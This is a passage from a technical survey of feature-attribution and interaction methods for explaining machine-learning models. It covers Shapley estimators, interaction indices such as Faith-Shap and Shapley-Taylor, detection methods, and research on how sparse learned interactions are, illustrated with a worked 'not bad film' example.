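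The guarantee covers how well the surrogate fits, so its implications for the scores depend on the model. In the film review, the exact Shapley values miss the outputs of four masks by 3 each, which gives a squared error of 36 if every mask counts once. With ε = 0.01, the estimated list of scores may be up to about 0.42 from the exact list in straight-line distance. For a purely additive model, L would be zero, so under the same guarantee the estimated scores would have to be exact. The formula also leaves out constant factors, so a user can't work out from it how many masks to draw. In tests by its inventors, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP software.

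### Fitting a model before sampling

Maximum sample reuse also uses every evaluation for all features, by writing each Shapley value as the difference between two weighted averages of v, one over sets that contain the feature and one over sets that don't. For "not", these averages are 0.5 and −1.5, so the Shapley value is 2. The method has a high variance, and Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) note in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the variance grows with the square of the output itself. If we added 100 to every output in the table, the Shapley values would stay the same, but the method would have to estimate a difference of 2 from two noisy averages near 100.

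Regression adjustment, which Witter and colleagues published in 2025, makes the quantity to sample smaller:

1. Run the network on a sample of masked inputs.
2. Fit a collection of decision trees, v̂, to the outputs.
3. Compute the exact Shapley values of v̂, which is fast for trees.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the error, v − v̂, by maximum sample reuse, and add them to the values from step 3.

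The last step is valid because Shapley values are linear and v is the sum of v̂ and the error. Suppose v̂ reproduces the film review's table except that it returns 1.8 instead of 2 whenever both "not" and "bad" are present. Its Shapley values are 1.9 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". The error is 0.2 for the two sets that contain both words and 0 elsewhere, so it adds 0.1 to each word's value. These corrections are easy to estimate, even with order sampling. Adding "not" changes the error by either 0 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 3, so 100 independent orders give a standard error of 0.01 instead of 0.3.

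Trees fitted to a sample may never match the network exactly, so without the correction in step 4, the scores would describe the trees instead of the network. Thies and colleagues prove that for single features, the variance of maximum sample reuse is at most of the order M²·log(d)/m, where M is the largest absolute value of the function and m is the number of samples. With the correction, M is the largest error of the trees instead of the largest output. The proof doesn't strictly cover this use, because steps 2 and 4 use the same samples, but the correction reliably improved single-feature scores in their tests.

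PolySHAP fits a richer surrogate without a separate correction. It adds terms for sets of features to KernelSHAP's regression and divides each term equally among the features in the set. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the scores approach the Shapley values whichever terms the user includes. Paired KernelSHAP already accounts for pairs, so PolySHAP improves on it only with terms for three or more features. A regression with all pairs and triples has 469 terms for 14 features. For 101 features, there are 166,650 triples alone, far more than most users could evaluate.

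Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. When PolySHAP included all triples of features, it was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, it could include only a few triples, and its advantage over KernelSHAP was smaller. Regression adjustment was the only other method with comparable accuracy, although it did poorly on one of the two artificial problems. The tabular tests favoured regression adjustment because the models being explained were random forests and its v̂ also consists of trees.

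### Networks that output Shapley values

All these methods have to be rerun for every prediction. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains a second network that takes an input x and returns all its Shapley values in one pass. Frye and colleagues' second network predicts v for one masked input at a time, so a user still has to combine many of its outputs to compute the Shapley values.

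Training doesn't require any known Shapley values. It minimises KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over the training inputs:

E[(v_x(S) − v_x(none) − Σ φᵢ(x))²], where the sum covers the features in S.

Here v_x is the value function for the input x, φᵢ(x) is the second network's score for feature i, and S is a random set drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. For each input, the scores that minimise this error and meet the sum constraint are the Shapley values. A flexible enough network with enough training would therefore output them exactly. Each training step needs only one random set S per input, because the network learns from many inputs at once.

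A later variant, stochastic amortization, trains the second network directly on noisy, quickly computed estimates of the scores. The scores from one random order would be enough. For "not", the training target would be −1 half the time and +5 half the time, and the network would minimize its expected squared error by predicting the average, 2. The estimates must be unbiased, because the network would learn any systematic error along with the scores.

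Both methods do most of their computation in training. If training takes 10 million evaluations of v and KernelSHAP would need 2,000 per prediction, training saves evaluations only after 5,000 explanations. These methods therefore suit a service that explains every decision, but not an engineer investigating a few errors. Training must also be repeated if the original model changes.

When the second network is wrong, the error may not be visible in its output. FastSHAP can enforce the correct sum by adding the same amount to every score. If the network returned −1, −3 and 0 for the film review, the scores would sum to −4 instead of 2, so FastSHAP would add 2 to each and return 1, −1 and 2. These scores have the correct sum, but "film" still has the highest one. Repeating the calculation gives the same result, whereas with a sampling method the differences between runs would reveal the uncertainty.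 Errors are most likely for inputs unlike the training data, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

A user can check the second network by comparing its scores with those of a sampling method on some of the inputs. If the scores are wrong, correcting them by using them as the starting model v̂ in a regression adjustment takes as many evaluations as computing a new explanation. Subtracting a fixed score for each word shifts all the changes due to "not" by the same amount, so they still differ by 6 and their standard deviation is still 3. For KernelSHAP, the second network's scores cancel out of the result.

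## Defining interactions between inputs

In "not bad film", the Shapley values of "bad" and "film" are both zero, so they don't distinguish the two words. Interaction methods can distinguish them because they give the pair "not bad" its own score.

Features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Measuring an interaction requires testing features in combination instead of one at a time. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces this practice to nineteenth-century farming experiments.

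### Joint effects and Möbius coefficients

The basic measure for two features i and j is the discrete derivative. If the features in a set T are already present, it is

Δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T).

For "not" and "bad" without any other word, this gives 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6. The number shows how much one word changes the effect of the other, such as from −3 to +3 for "bad". For a larger set S, the formula is

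Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T, L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S.

The Möbius coefficient a(S), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend, is the discrete derivative of S when no other feature is present. It equals v(S) minus the coefficients of all smaller subsets of S. In the film review, the coefficients are the outputs of the three simple tables that gave the Shapley values: −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +6 for the pair. Every other set has a coefficient of 0. The coefficients of all subsets of S, including S itself, sum to v(S), so the value for "not bad" is −1 − 3 + 6 = 2. The coefficients therefore reproduce the table exactly, but there are as many of them as rows in the table.

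As the four conditions require, a Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the features in its set:

φᵢ = Σ a(S)/|S|, where the sum covers all sets S that contain i.

This gives −3 + 6/2 = 0 for "bad". Different functions can therefore have the same Shapley values, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. A model that returned +2 whenever "not" was present and ignored "bad" would also have the scores 2, 0 and 0.

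Statisticians often use a broader definition of interaction. A set of features interacts if we cannot write the function as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the set. Suppose v is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. The Möbius coefficient is 1 for the three together and 0 for every pair. Each pair still interacts under the broader definition, because its discrete derivative is 1 when the third feature is present. Two methods that use different definitions can therefore give different answers about whether a pair interacts, and both can be correct.

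### Four interaction indices

With more than a few features, there are too many Möbius coefficients to read. An interaction index scores only sets of features up to a chosen size, called the maximum order. It must then assign the effects of larger sets to the sets it scores, and indices differ mainly in how they do this.

Shapley's four conditions extend to sets of features. Linearity and symmetry keep their meaning, and any set that contains a dummy feature scores zero. Efficiency requires the scores of all sets to add up to v(all) − v(none). But Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that these conditions determine a unique index only at order one, where they give the Shapley value. At higher orders, each index needs a further condition to make it unique.

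The oldest of the four is the Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999. Its score for a set S is

I(S) = Σ [|T|!·(d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T),

where T runs over all sets of other features. The weights come from treating S as a single player who arrives in random order among the other features. The extra condition is recursive: the score of a pair is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. For "not" and "bad" this is 5 − (−1) = 6.

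This index does not meet the efficiency condition. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values, so the scores for the film review are 2, 0 and 0 for the words and 6 for the pair. They add up to 8, while the model's output is 2.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct the total. The largest sets keep their scores from the Shapley interaction index, and smaller sets receive a correction each time the maximum order n rises:

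Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B · Σ I(S and K), where K runs over sets of n − |S| other features.

B is the Bernoulli number with index n − |S|, and the Bernoulli numbers begin 1, −½, 1/6, 0. At order two, the formula therefore subtracts half the sum of a feature's pair scores from its individual score, so "not" gets 2 − 3 = −1 and "bad" gets 0 − 3 = −3.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, take a different approach. With a maximum order of k, every set smaller than k receives its Möbius coefficient, and every set of exactly k features receives

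(k/d) · Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(d − 1, |T|).

This equals the average discrete derivative over random orders of the features, where T contains the features that come before every member of S. Under the extra condition, called interaction distribution, no part of a larger set's pure joint effect can be assigned to a set with fewer than k features.

Faith-Shap extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It chooses scores E(R) for all sets R of up to ℓ features to minimise

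Σ w(S) · (v(S) − Σ E(R))², where the inner sum covers the sets R contained in S.

The weights w(S) are the same as in KernelSHAP, and the fit must be exact for the empty and full sets. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index based on such a regression meets all four extended conditions.

With a maximum order of two, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all assign −1 to "not", −3 to "bad" and +6 to the pair. The three methods always agree when v has no joint effects involving more inputs than the maximum order.

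### A game that separates the indices

The game worth 1 only when all three features are present does contain a larger effect. The table shows the order-two scores for this game and for the same game with four features.

| Index | Single, three features | Pair, three features | Single, four features | Pair, four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
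| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

The pair scores differ because the indices weight the presence of other features differently. If each other feature is present with probability t, the average joint effect of a pair among three features is t, because the pair has a joint effect only when the third feature is present. The Shapley interaction index averages over all values of t equally, which gives 1/2. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − t), which is greatest for nearly empty sets, and gives 1/3. Faith-Shap uses 6t(1 − t), which is greatest for half-full sets, and also gives 1/2. With four features, the average joint effect is t², and all three results differ.

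Single features score −1/6 under Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values because the three pairs add up to 1.5 and the total must be 1. A negative score looks wrong for a feature that never lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for a related problem. If a model adds 1 for each of three features and another 12 when all three are present, subtracting each feature's share of the pair scores from its Shapley value leaves −1, although each feature adds 1 on its own.

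Faith-Shap's negative scores improve the fit to the whole table. When two of the three features are present, the model returns 0, but the Faith-Shap scores add up to 1/6 and the Shapley-Taylor scores to 1/3. When only one is present, Shapley-Taylor is exactly right and Faith-Shap is off by 1/6. Over the six sets with one or two features, the squared errors add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

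### Choosing an index

Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with a game in which eleven people can work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. In a larger group, each person adds 1 to the payoff, but each pair reduces it by 0.1 because people may fail to cooperate. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the game's values of 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each person and +0.1 to each pair, so the pairs appear helpful. For a group of five, whose payoff is 4, the Faith-Shap scores add up to just under 4 and the Shapley-Taylor scores to 1. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives what a person achieves alone, which Faith-Shap overstates by 0.95.

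Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer a different test case, a majority vote in which a committee of three passes a motion if at least two members support it. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each member and 1/3 to each pair, which fits the intuition that a majority depends on members acting together. But scoring pairs as well as single features can still produce misleading zeros. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 because two members have a joint effect of +1 if the third is absent and −1 if the third already supports the motion, so the effects cancel as they did for "bad". Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values also give each pair 0, and they give each member 1/3.

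Shapley-Taylor suits a user who wants each single-feature score to show what that feature does alone, and Faith-Shap suits one who wants to predict the model's output on masked inputs. The Shapley interaction index can compare pairs when the sum of the scores doesn't matter. With n-Shapley values, a user can start from ordinary Shapley values and raise the order until the scores stop changing. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values are all efficient, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that at order two, splitting each pair's score equally between its two features recovers the ordinary Shapley values from any of them.

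Bordt and von Luxburg used their decomposition to measure the average order of interactions in several kinds of classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to similar training examples, had a very high average order but tended to be less accurate than a model without interactions. They note that its predictions are still easy to explain by showing the similar examples, so a model with high-order interactions isn't necessarily hard to understand.

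Estimating interaction scores takes more computation than estimating Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model's sentiment scores for 15-word film reviews, where exact interaction scores take 32,768 evaluations. Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, while Shapley-Taylor needed 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index needed 3,960. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the index, because Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with regression and the other two with random orders.

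When v is an average over examples, errors in v can also look like interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with an artificial function that contained only one joint effect. Averaging over too few examples produced spurious effects of smaller sets of inputs. With enough examples, they could measure a three-way effect precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way effect, but measuring it precisely would have taken too many examples.

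Pair scores find combinations like "not bad" in real models. In the review "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score in the BERT model, but their Faith-Shap interaction was +0.818. Dhamdhere and colleagues found an interaction for the negation in "won't be disappointed" equal to 0.778 of the total change in a smaller network's output. Both teams selected interesting cases, so these results don't show how often such interactions occur.

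### Whether there is a unique index

Each uniqueness theorem is correct but relies on its own extra condition. Tsai and colleagues call the recursive and interaction distribution conditions less natural than Shapley's original ones. Their own requirement, that the scores fit the whole table, is also a choice, and a user who only cares about what each feature does alone has no reason to accept it.

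The n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree when the maximum order equals the number of features, because all three then equal the Möbius coefficients. These coefficients still depend on starting from an empty input. If we start from the full phrase and measure the effect of removing words, as in occlusion, "not" is worth +5 and "bad" +3, and only the pair's value of 6 stays the same.

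The coefficients also depend on v. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing a function as a sum of terms for sets of features corresponds to exactly one value function, and vice versa, so choosing v determines the decomposition. The coefficients depend on the output's scale too. In the earlier example of a language model's response with a probability of 0.99, each of two sentences added 3 to the log odds. The sentences don't interact on that scale, but on the probability scale their discrete derivative is about −0.5.

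### Neural Interaction Detection

Testing every set of features quickly becomes impossible, so some methods use the structure of a network to find likely interactions. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, observed that features can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, reads the weights of a trained feedforward network:

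1. Train the network with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero.
2. Estimate the influence of each unit in the first hidden layer by multiplying the absolute weights along every path from the unit to the output and adding up the results.
3. At each of these units, rank the features by the size of their weights, and consider the top two, the top three and so on.
4. Score each of these sets by the unit's influence times an average of the set's weights. The average must be zero if any of the weights is zero, as the minimum is.
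5. Add up the scores across units, rank the sets, and decide how many to keep by fitting a simpler model that contains them.

Suppose a unit has an influence of 0.5 and weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.1 on three features. If we use the smallest absolute weight as the average, the first two features score 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and all three together score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With 40 features, each unit contributes only 39 candidate sets instead of about a trillion. Once the network is trained, ranking the candidates requires no model evaluations.

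Tsang and colleagues report that the method detected interactions as well as or significantly better than earlier methods on simulated and real data. But its scores describe the network in general and don't explain individual predictions. Because the method uses absolute values, it can also overstate a unit's influence. If a unit affects the output through two paths with weights of +1 and −1, the effects may cancel, but the method counts the unit's influence as 2. A network can also mix the separate effects of two features in one unit, which looks like an interaction. To reduce this problem, Tsang and colleagues tested a version with a small additional network for each feature, which can represent that feature's separate effect.

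### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2021, explains a single prediction and requires access to the network's derivatives. It applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives feature i a score, and the second treats that score as a function to explain and measures how much feature j contributes to it. For two different features and a baseline b, the result is

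(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

where α and β run from 0 to 1 and the second derivative is taken at b + αβ(x − b). In practice, one computes second derivatives at points between the baseline and the input and averages them with the appropriate weights.

Integrated Hessians assigns part of each joint effect to single features. Suppose the smooth function f = −n − 3b + 6nb reproduces the film review's table, where n and b are 1 if "not" and "bad" are present. With a baseline of zero, the method gives the pair only 3 of its 6 and adds 1.5 to each word, so "not" gets 0.5 and "bad" gets −1.5. The scores still add up to 2, but "not" appears positive by itself, although its effect alone is −1.

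Baniecki and colleagues found similar leakage in a small transformer that adds whole numbers. Integrated Hessians correctly highlighted the interaction between a minus sign and the 5 after it, but also gave the minus sign its own score, although it has no effect without a number. Their alternative keeps one feature at its actual value and measures how the others change its attribution. The Shapley value of "not" is −1 without "bad" and 2 with it, so this method assigns −1 to "not" alone and +3 to the influence of "bad" on it. The alternative works with any attribution method, but has to rerun that method for each masked input.

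Second derivatives cause two further problems. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when its features interact. Users therefore have to replace the ReLUs with a smooth function, which changes the model slightly. Computing scores for all pairs also takes roughly one additional backward pass per feature at every point, which is a lot of computation for large inputs.

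### Archipelago

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu published in 2020, only requires running the model on masked inputs. It saves evaluations by measuring each pair in just two contexts:

1. Compute the discrete derivative of every pair when all other features are absent, and again when all others are present.
2. Square the two results and average them. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.
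3. Select the pairs with the highest values, and merge pairs that share a feature into larger groups.
4. Score each group S by v(S) − v(none).

In the film review, the discrete derivative of "not" and "bad" is 6 in both contexts, so the pair gets 36 in step 2 and the other pairs get 0. The method then gives the group "not bad" a score of +2 and "film" a score of 0. Unlike the Möbius coefficient of 6, the +2 includes the words' separate effects. Readers may find the +2 easier to understand because it is the sentiment that the model assigns to the phrase.

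In the committee example, the squares of the effects +1 and −1 average 1, so Archipelago detects the interaction that the Shapley interaction index misses. For a photograph with 40 patches, the first step takes 1,642 evaluations. The method never tests cases where some but not all of the other features are present, so it can miss a joint effect that appears only in those cases. When it does, the group scores may not add up to the difference between v(all) and v(none).

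### Dependence between features

Two features are statistically dependent if one carries information about the other. Dependence is a property of the data, while an interaction is a property of the function the model computes, and conditional averages of the model's output combine the effects of both.

The two-sensor model is linear, so it contains no interaction. With a baseline of zero, the discrete derivative is 1 − 3 − (−2) + 0 = 0. With conditional averages, it is 1 − 1.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. The second value is nonzero because each reading helps to predict the other.

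With conditional averages, even a feature that the model ignores can appear to interact with another. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the second of two identical inputs. For the input (1, 1), the conditional average is ½ when neither input is known and 1 when either or both are known. The discrete derivative is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½, which is nonzero because the two inputs carry the same information. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) likewise finds that Shapley-Taylor meets a "Functional Null" condition with marginal averages but not with conditional ones.

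Marginal averages avoid this confusion. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions beyond a given order, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap computed at that order with marginal averages recover the model's terms, even when the features are dependent. Conditional averages guarantee this only when the features are independent.

But marginal averages and fixed baselines can show interactions that never affect a real prediction. Suppose a third sensor always matches the second, and the model adds the square of their difference to its output. This term is zero for every real input. If both sensors read 2 and the baseline is zero, replacing either reading with its baseline value makes the term 4, so the discrete derivative for the pair is 0 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −8. The function does contain this interaction, but only for inputs that the sensors never produce.

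Dependence in the data can also lead a model to learn interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts house prices, replacing removed features with their average values. In most of the influential pairs, the interaction had the opposite sign to the features' separate effects, so the second feature added less when the first was already present. They suspect this is because the features are correlated. Because they used a fixed baseline, this overlap is a property of the forest and not just of the data.

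*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) returns to the statistics of designed experiments. The method divides each feature into bins and fits a table of effects for each feature and each pair of features to the network's outputs. Kim, Choi and colleagues report that it recovered known interactions more accurately than sampling methods from the SHAP family, on artificial data and on tabular data with a small or moderate number of features. However, they define the true interactions with conditional averages. By this definition, the linear two-sensor model has an interaction of −0.5 at the reading (3, 2), but the fitted tables would show almost none if the data covered every combination of bins.

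## Whether a few interactions account for a network's output

An input with n features has 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients, one for each set of features. In the film review, only "not", "bad" and the pair have nonzero coefficients. Sparsity is the claim that trained networks also have only a few interactions far from zero in any one prediction. Explanations based on interactions depend on sparsity, because nobody could read the million or so coefficients of a twenty-word input. If only 50 of them matter, a person can read the list, and algorithms can find them without testing every set.

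Much of the theory comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also makes the stronger claim that the few large interactions are concepts the network has learned. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) give the example of the sentence "he is a green hand", where an interaction between "green" and "hand" may push the network's output towards the meaning "beginner".

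### AND and OR interactions

Möbius coefficients reproduce the model's output on every masked input, a property the group calls universal matching. This holds for any function. If we filled the film review's table with random numbers, the coefficients would still reproduce it perfectly, but almost certainly none of them would be zero. The evidence about how networks work is therefore how few terms it takes to reproduce their output, not the fact that exact reproduction is possible.

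A Möbius coefficient describes an AND relationship, since it counts only when all features in its set are present. Some outputs depend on an OR relationship instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, use the sentence "the movie is disappointing and uninspiring", where either adjective alone makes the review negative. If the output is −2 whenever at least one adjective is present, the Möbius coefficients are −2 for each adjective and +2 for the pair, but a single OR interaction of −2 describes the same behaviour.

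The group therefore splits the output into two parts,

v_and(S) = ½·v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½·v(S) − γ(S),

and explains the first part with AND interactions and the second with OR interactions. It chooses the numbers γ(S) to make the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions as small as possible.

This search finds shorter descriptions, but they need not be unique. The table shows three for the film review.

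| Description | "not" | "bad" | Either word | Both words | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | −1 | −3 | 0 | +6 | 10 |
| AND and OR, first solution | 0 | −2 | −1 | +5 | 8 |
| AND and OR, second solution | +2 | 0 | −3 | +3 | 8 |

Each row has three nonzero terms and reproduces every output exactly. The last two rows reach the smallest possible sum, but "not" by itself is negative, neutral or positive depending on the row. Sparsity found this way is also partly a result of searching for the sparsest description available.

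### The sparsity theorem

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove that, under three assumptions, AND interactions are sparse. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(none) over all sets S of m features.

1. No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m grows. In other words, the network becomes more confident, on average, as it sees more of the input.
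3. Confidence doesn't collapse when features are missing. For any m′ smaller than m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m). If p = 1, a network that sees half the features must keep at least half its score on average. If p = 10, a thousandth is enough.

The proof adds up all interactions of k features and calls the total A(k). Each average output is a weighted sum of these totals:

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k).

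The second and third assumptions keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p · ū(1), which limits how large the totals can be. If the interactions of one order mostly have the same sign, a limited total leaves room for only a limited number of large ones. The number with an absolute value of at least τ is then at most of the order

n^(p+δ) / (τ·|η|),

where η is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel, and δ is a correction that depends on the network. If p is 1.5 and everything else stays the same, going from 10 features to 100 raises this limit by a factor of about 32. The number of possible interactions rises by a factor of more than 10²⁷.

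The bound becomes weak when positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, because η is then close to zero. The correction δ can also be large if the totals of different orders cancel one another. So the theorem can't establish that a particular network's interactions are sparse without measurements of η and δ.

The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for sparsity. In the film review, the average outputs for zero, one, two and three words are 0, −1.33, −0.67 and 2. These averages violate the second assumption, but the Möbius coefficients are still sparse.

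Ren and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails. They trained a small network to report whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones, which depends on every digit. It classified all its training examples correctly, but p was between about 10 and 20. Random noise in the output is also a problem. The coefficient of a set of ten features is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent noise in those outputs becomes 32 times as large in the coefficient. This would affect explanations of language models that generate a new random answer for each masked prompt.

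### Counting interactions in language models

To test the theorem, Ren and colleagues gave three open language models the beginnings of 1,000 passages and explained the next word each model predicted. They used ten meaningful words from each passage as features and left the other words visible. They counted an interaction if its absolute value was more than 5 percent of the largest absolute value.

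| Model | Interactions counted, out of 1,024 | Upper bound from the theorem | Passages that met the second assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 90% |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 85% |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 87% |

The models needed far fewer interactions than the theorem allows. In passages that violated the second assumption, the averages were higher, between 43 and 80, but still small. The measured values of p were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5.

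Some choices in the experiment helped produce these low counts. The researchers discarded passages where the model had low confidence or predicted a word such as "the". Before counting, they also adjusted the outputs by up to 4 percent of the difference between v(all) and v(none) to remove noise. The counts also depend on the threshold, which excludes the remaining 970 or so interactions. Ren and colleagues report that the strength of these interactions falls off roughly exponentially. If each instead had 4 percent of the strength of the largest interaction, none would count, but together they could outweigh all the others.

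Ten words is also a short input, and it is uncertain how the number of interactions grows with longer ones. Zhang and colleagues give the theorem's exponent as 0.9 to 1.2, while *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 1.9 to 2.2. For 100 features, the highest of these values predicts about 400 times as many interactions as the lowest.

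### Interactions shared between inputs and networks

Li and Zhang raised the objection to their own group's work that the interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, with no meaning of their own. They reasoned that real concepts should recur in other inputs and networks. Their tests used tables, small images and three-dimensional scans, many of them divided by hand into eight to ten meaningful parts, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike.

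- **Other inputs.** For each class, they listed the 30 to 100 interactions that were most often large. These lists covered more than 60 to 80 percent of the large interactions in a typical input. A random list of 100 would cover about 20 percent if the inputs had nine parts.
- **Other networks.** Between 50 and 95 percent of one network's large interactions were also large in a second network trained for the same task. The strongest interactions had the most overlap, and randomly chosen sets had less than 5 percent.
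- **Consistent direction.** When an interaction was large in several inputs of the same class, it had the same sign in more than 80 percent of them on average. The lowest possible score on this measure is 50 percent.

Li and Zhang then tried to make the effect disappear by training networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs. Fewer interactions recurred, and their signs became less consistent. In another experiment, they coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red, so that a network could classify the images by colour alone. Interactions between image patches then became much weaker.

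These results are good evidence that the interactions aren't arbitrary, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the same interactions will recur, only that an exact decomposition always exists. But two networks with similar outputs on the same masked inputs will tend to have similar interactions, even if they are very different inside. The tests therefore show that the networks' responses have a stable structure, but they can't show that a network represents "light and front wheel" as a concept.

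### How interactions change during training

The group has also followed interactions while networks learn. Zhang and colleagues trained seven networks on six datasets of images, text and three-dimensional shapes, and measured the total strength of the interactions of each order. They found two phases:

1. An untrained network has mostly interactions of medium order. Early training removes these and the high-order ones, and strengthens interactions among a few features.
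2. Later training adds interactions of higher and higher order. Soon after this phase begins, the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data starts to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

Ren and colleagues (2024) derived this pattern mathematically and found that the theory predicted it well in real networks. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) instead separates the phases by the error gap itself, and reports that higher-order interactions are weaker than lower-order ones by the end of normal learning.

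The number of sets of each size helps explain the starting point. Ten patches form 252 sets of five, but only ten sets of one and one set of ten. If an untrained network's outputs were independent random numbers, the total strength of its Möbius coefficients would peak at sets of six. The first phase would then be mostly real structure replacing noise.

Whether high-order interactions cause overfitting is less clear. The two appear at about the same time, and the group finds that high-order interactions in training data are less likely to recur in test data. But Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on test data keeps rising during the second phase, so the network must still be learning something useful.

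### Fine-tuning language models

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on examples of good answers. They wanted to know why fine-tuning sometimes improves a model and sometimes harms it. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions, in seven combinations of model and dataset.

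At each stage, they sorted the interactions behind the first word of the answer into three groups: removed interactions, which were present before fine-tuning but had disappeared; preserved interactions, which had been present throughout; and new interactions, which were all the others. They measured the interactions' quality by the share of their strength that also appeared with the same sign in a different model, and by the share that remained after positive and negative effects cancelled.

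Fine-tuning removed interactions mostly within about the first 1,000 training steps. These interactions mostly involved many words, almost never appeared in the other model, and cancelled one another almost completely. The preserved interactions involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half their strength also appeared in the other model. The few new interactions that emerged early resembled the preserved ones. Many more emerged later, as the gap between training and test error widened, and these resembled the removed ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely teaches the model reliable new patterns, so developers should stop it early.

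Each step used 64 examples, so even the early stage's 1,000 steps made more than one pass through the 58,000 comments in the emotion dataset. Training then continued for up to 30 passes, so overfitting is unsurprising.

The definitions also favour the conclusion. An original interaction that drops below the threshold once and then returns counts as new, which may inflate the number of unreliable new interactions. Cancellation is also a doubtful sign of noise. In the film review, the coefficients −1, −3 and +6 add up to 2, and their absolute values to 10. Only 20 percent of the strength remains after cancellation, even though the three coefficients describe the model completely.

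Zhang and colleagues also predicted the answer from each group of interactions separately. The removed interactions predicted it poorly, but largely because their effects cancel. Effects that add up to zero give log odds of zero, and so a probability of one half, whatever the correct answer is. The comparison with a different model is better evidence, because preserved interactions are not more widely shared by definition.

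### Whether strong interactions contain strong subsets

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, provides independent support for sparsity. The researchers studied film reviews of 256 to 512 words and images with captions. They fitted decision trees to the models' outputs on masked inputs and rewrote the trees as a sum of interactions. About 200 terms matched the faithfulness of the full sum, although a review has at least 2²⁵⁶ possible terms.

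These terms are Fourier coefficients rather than Möbius coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a set T is

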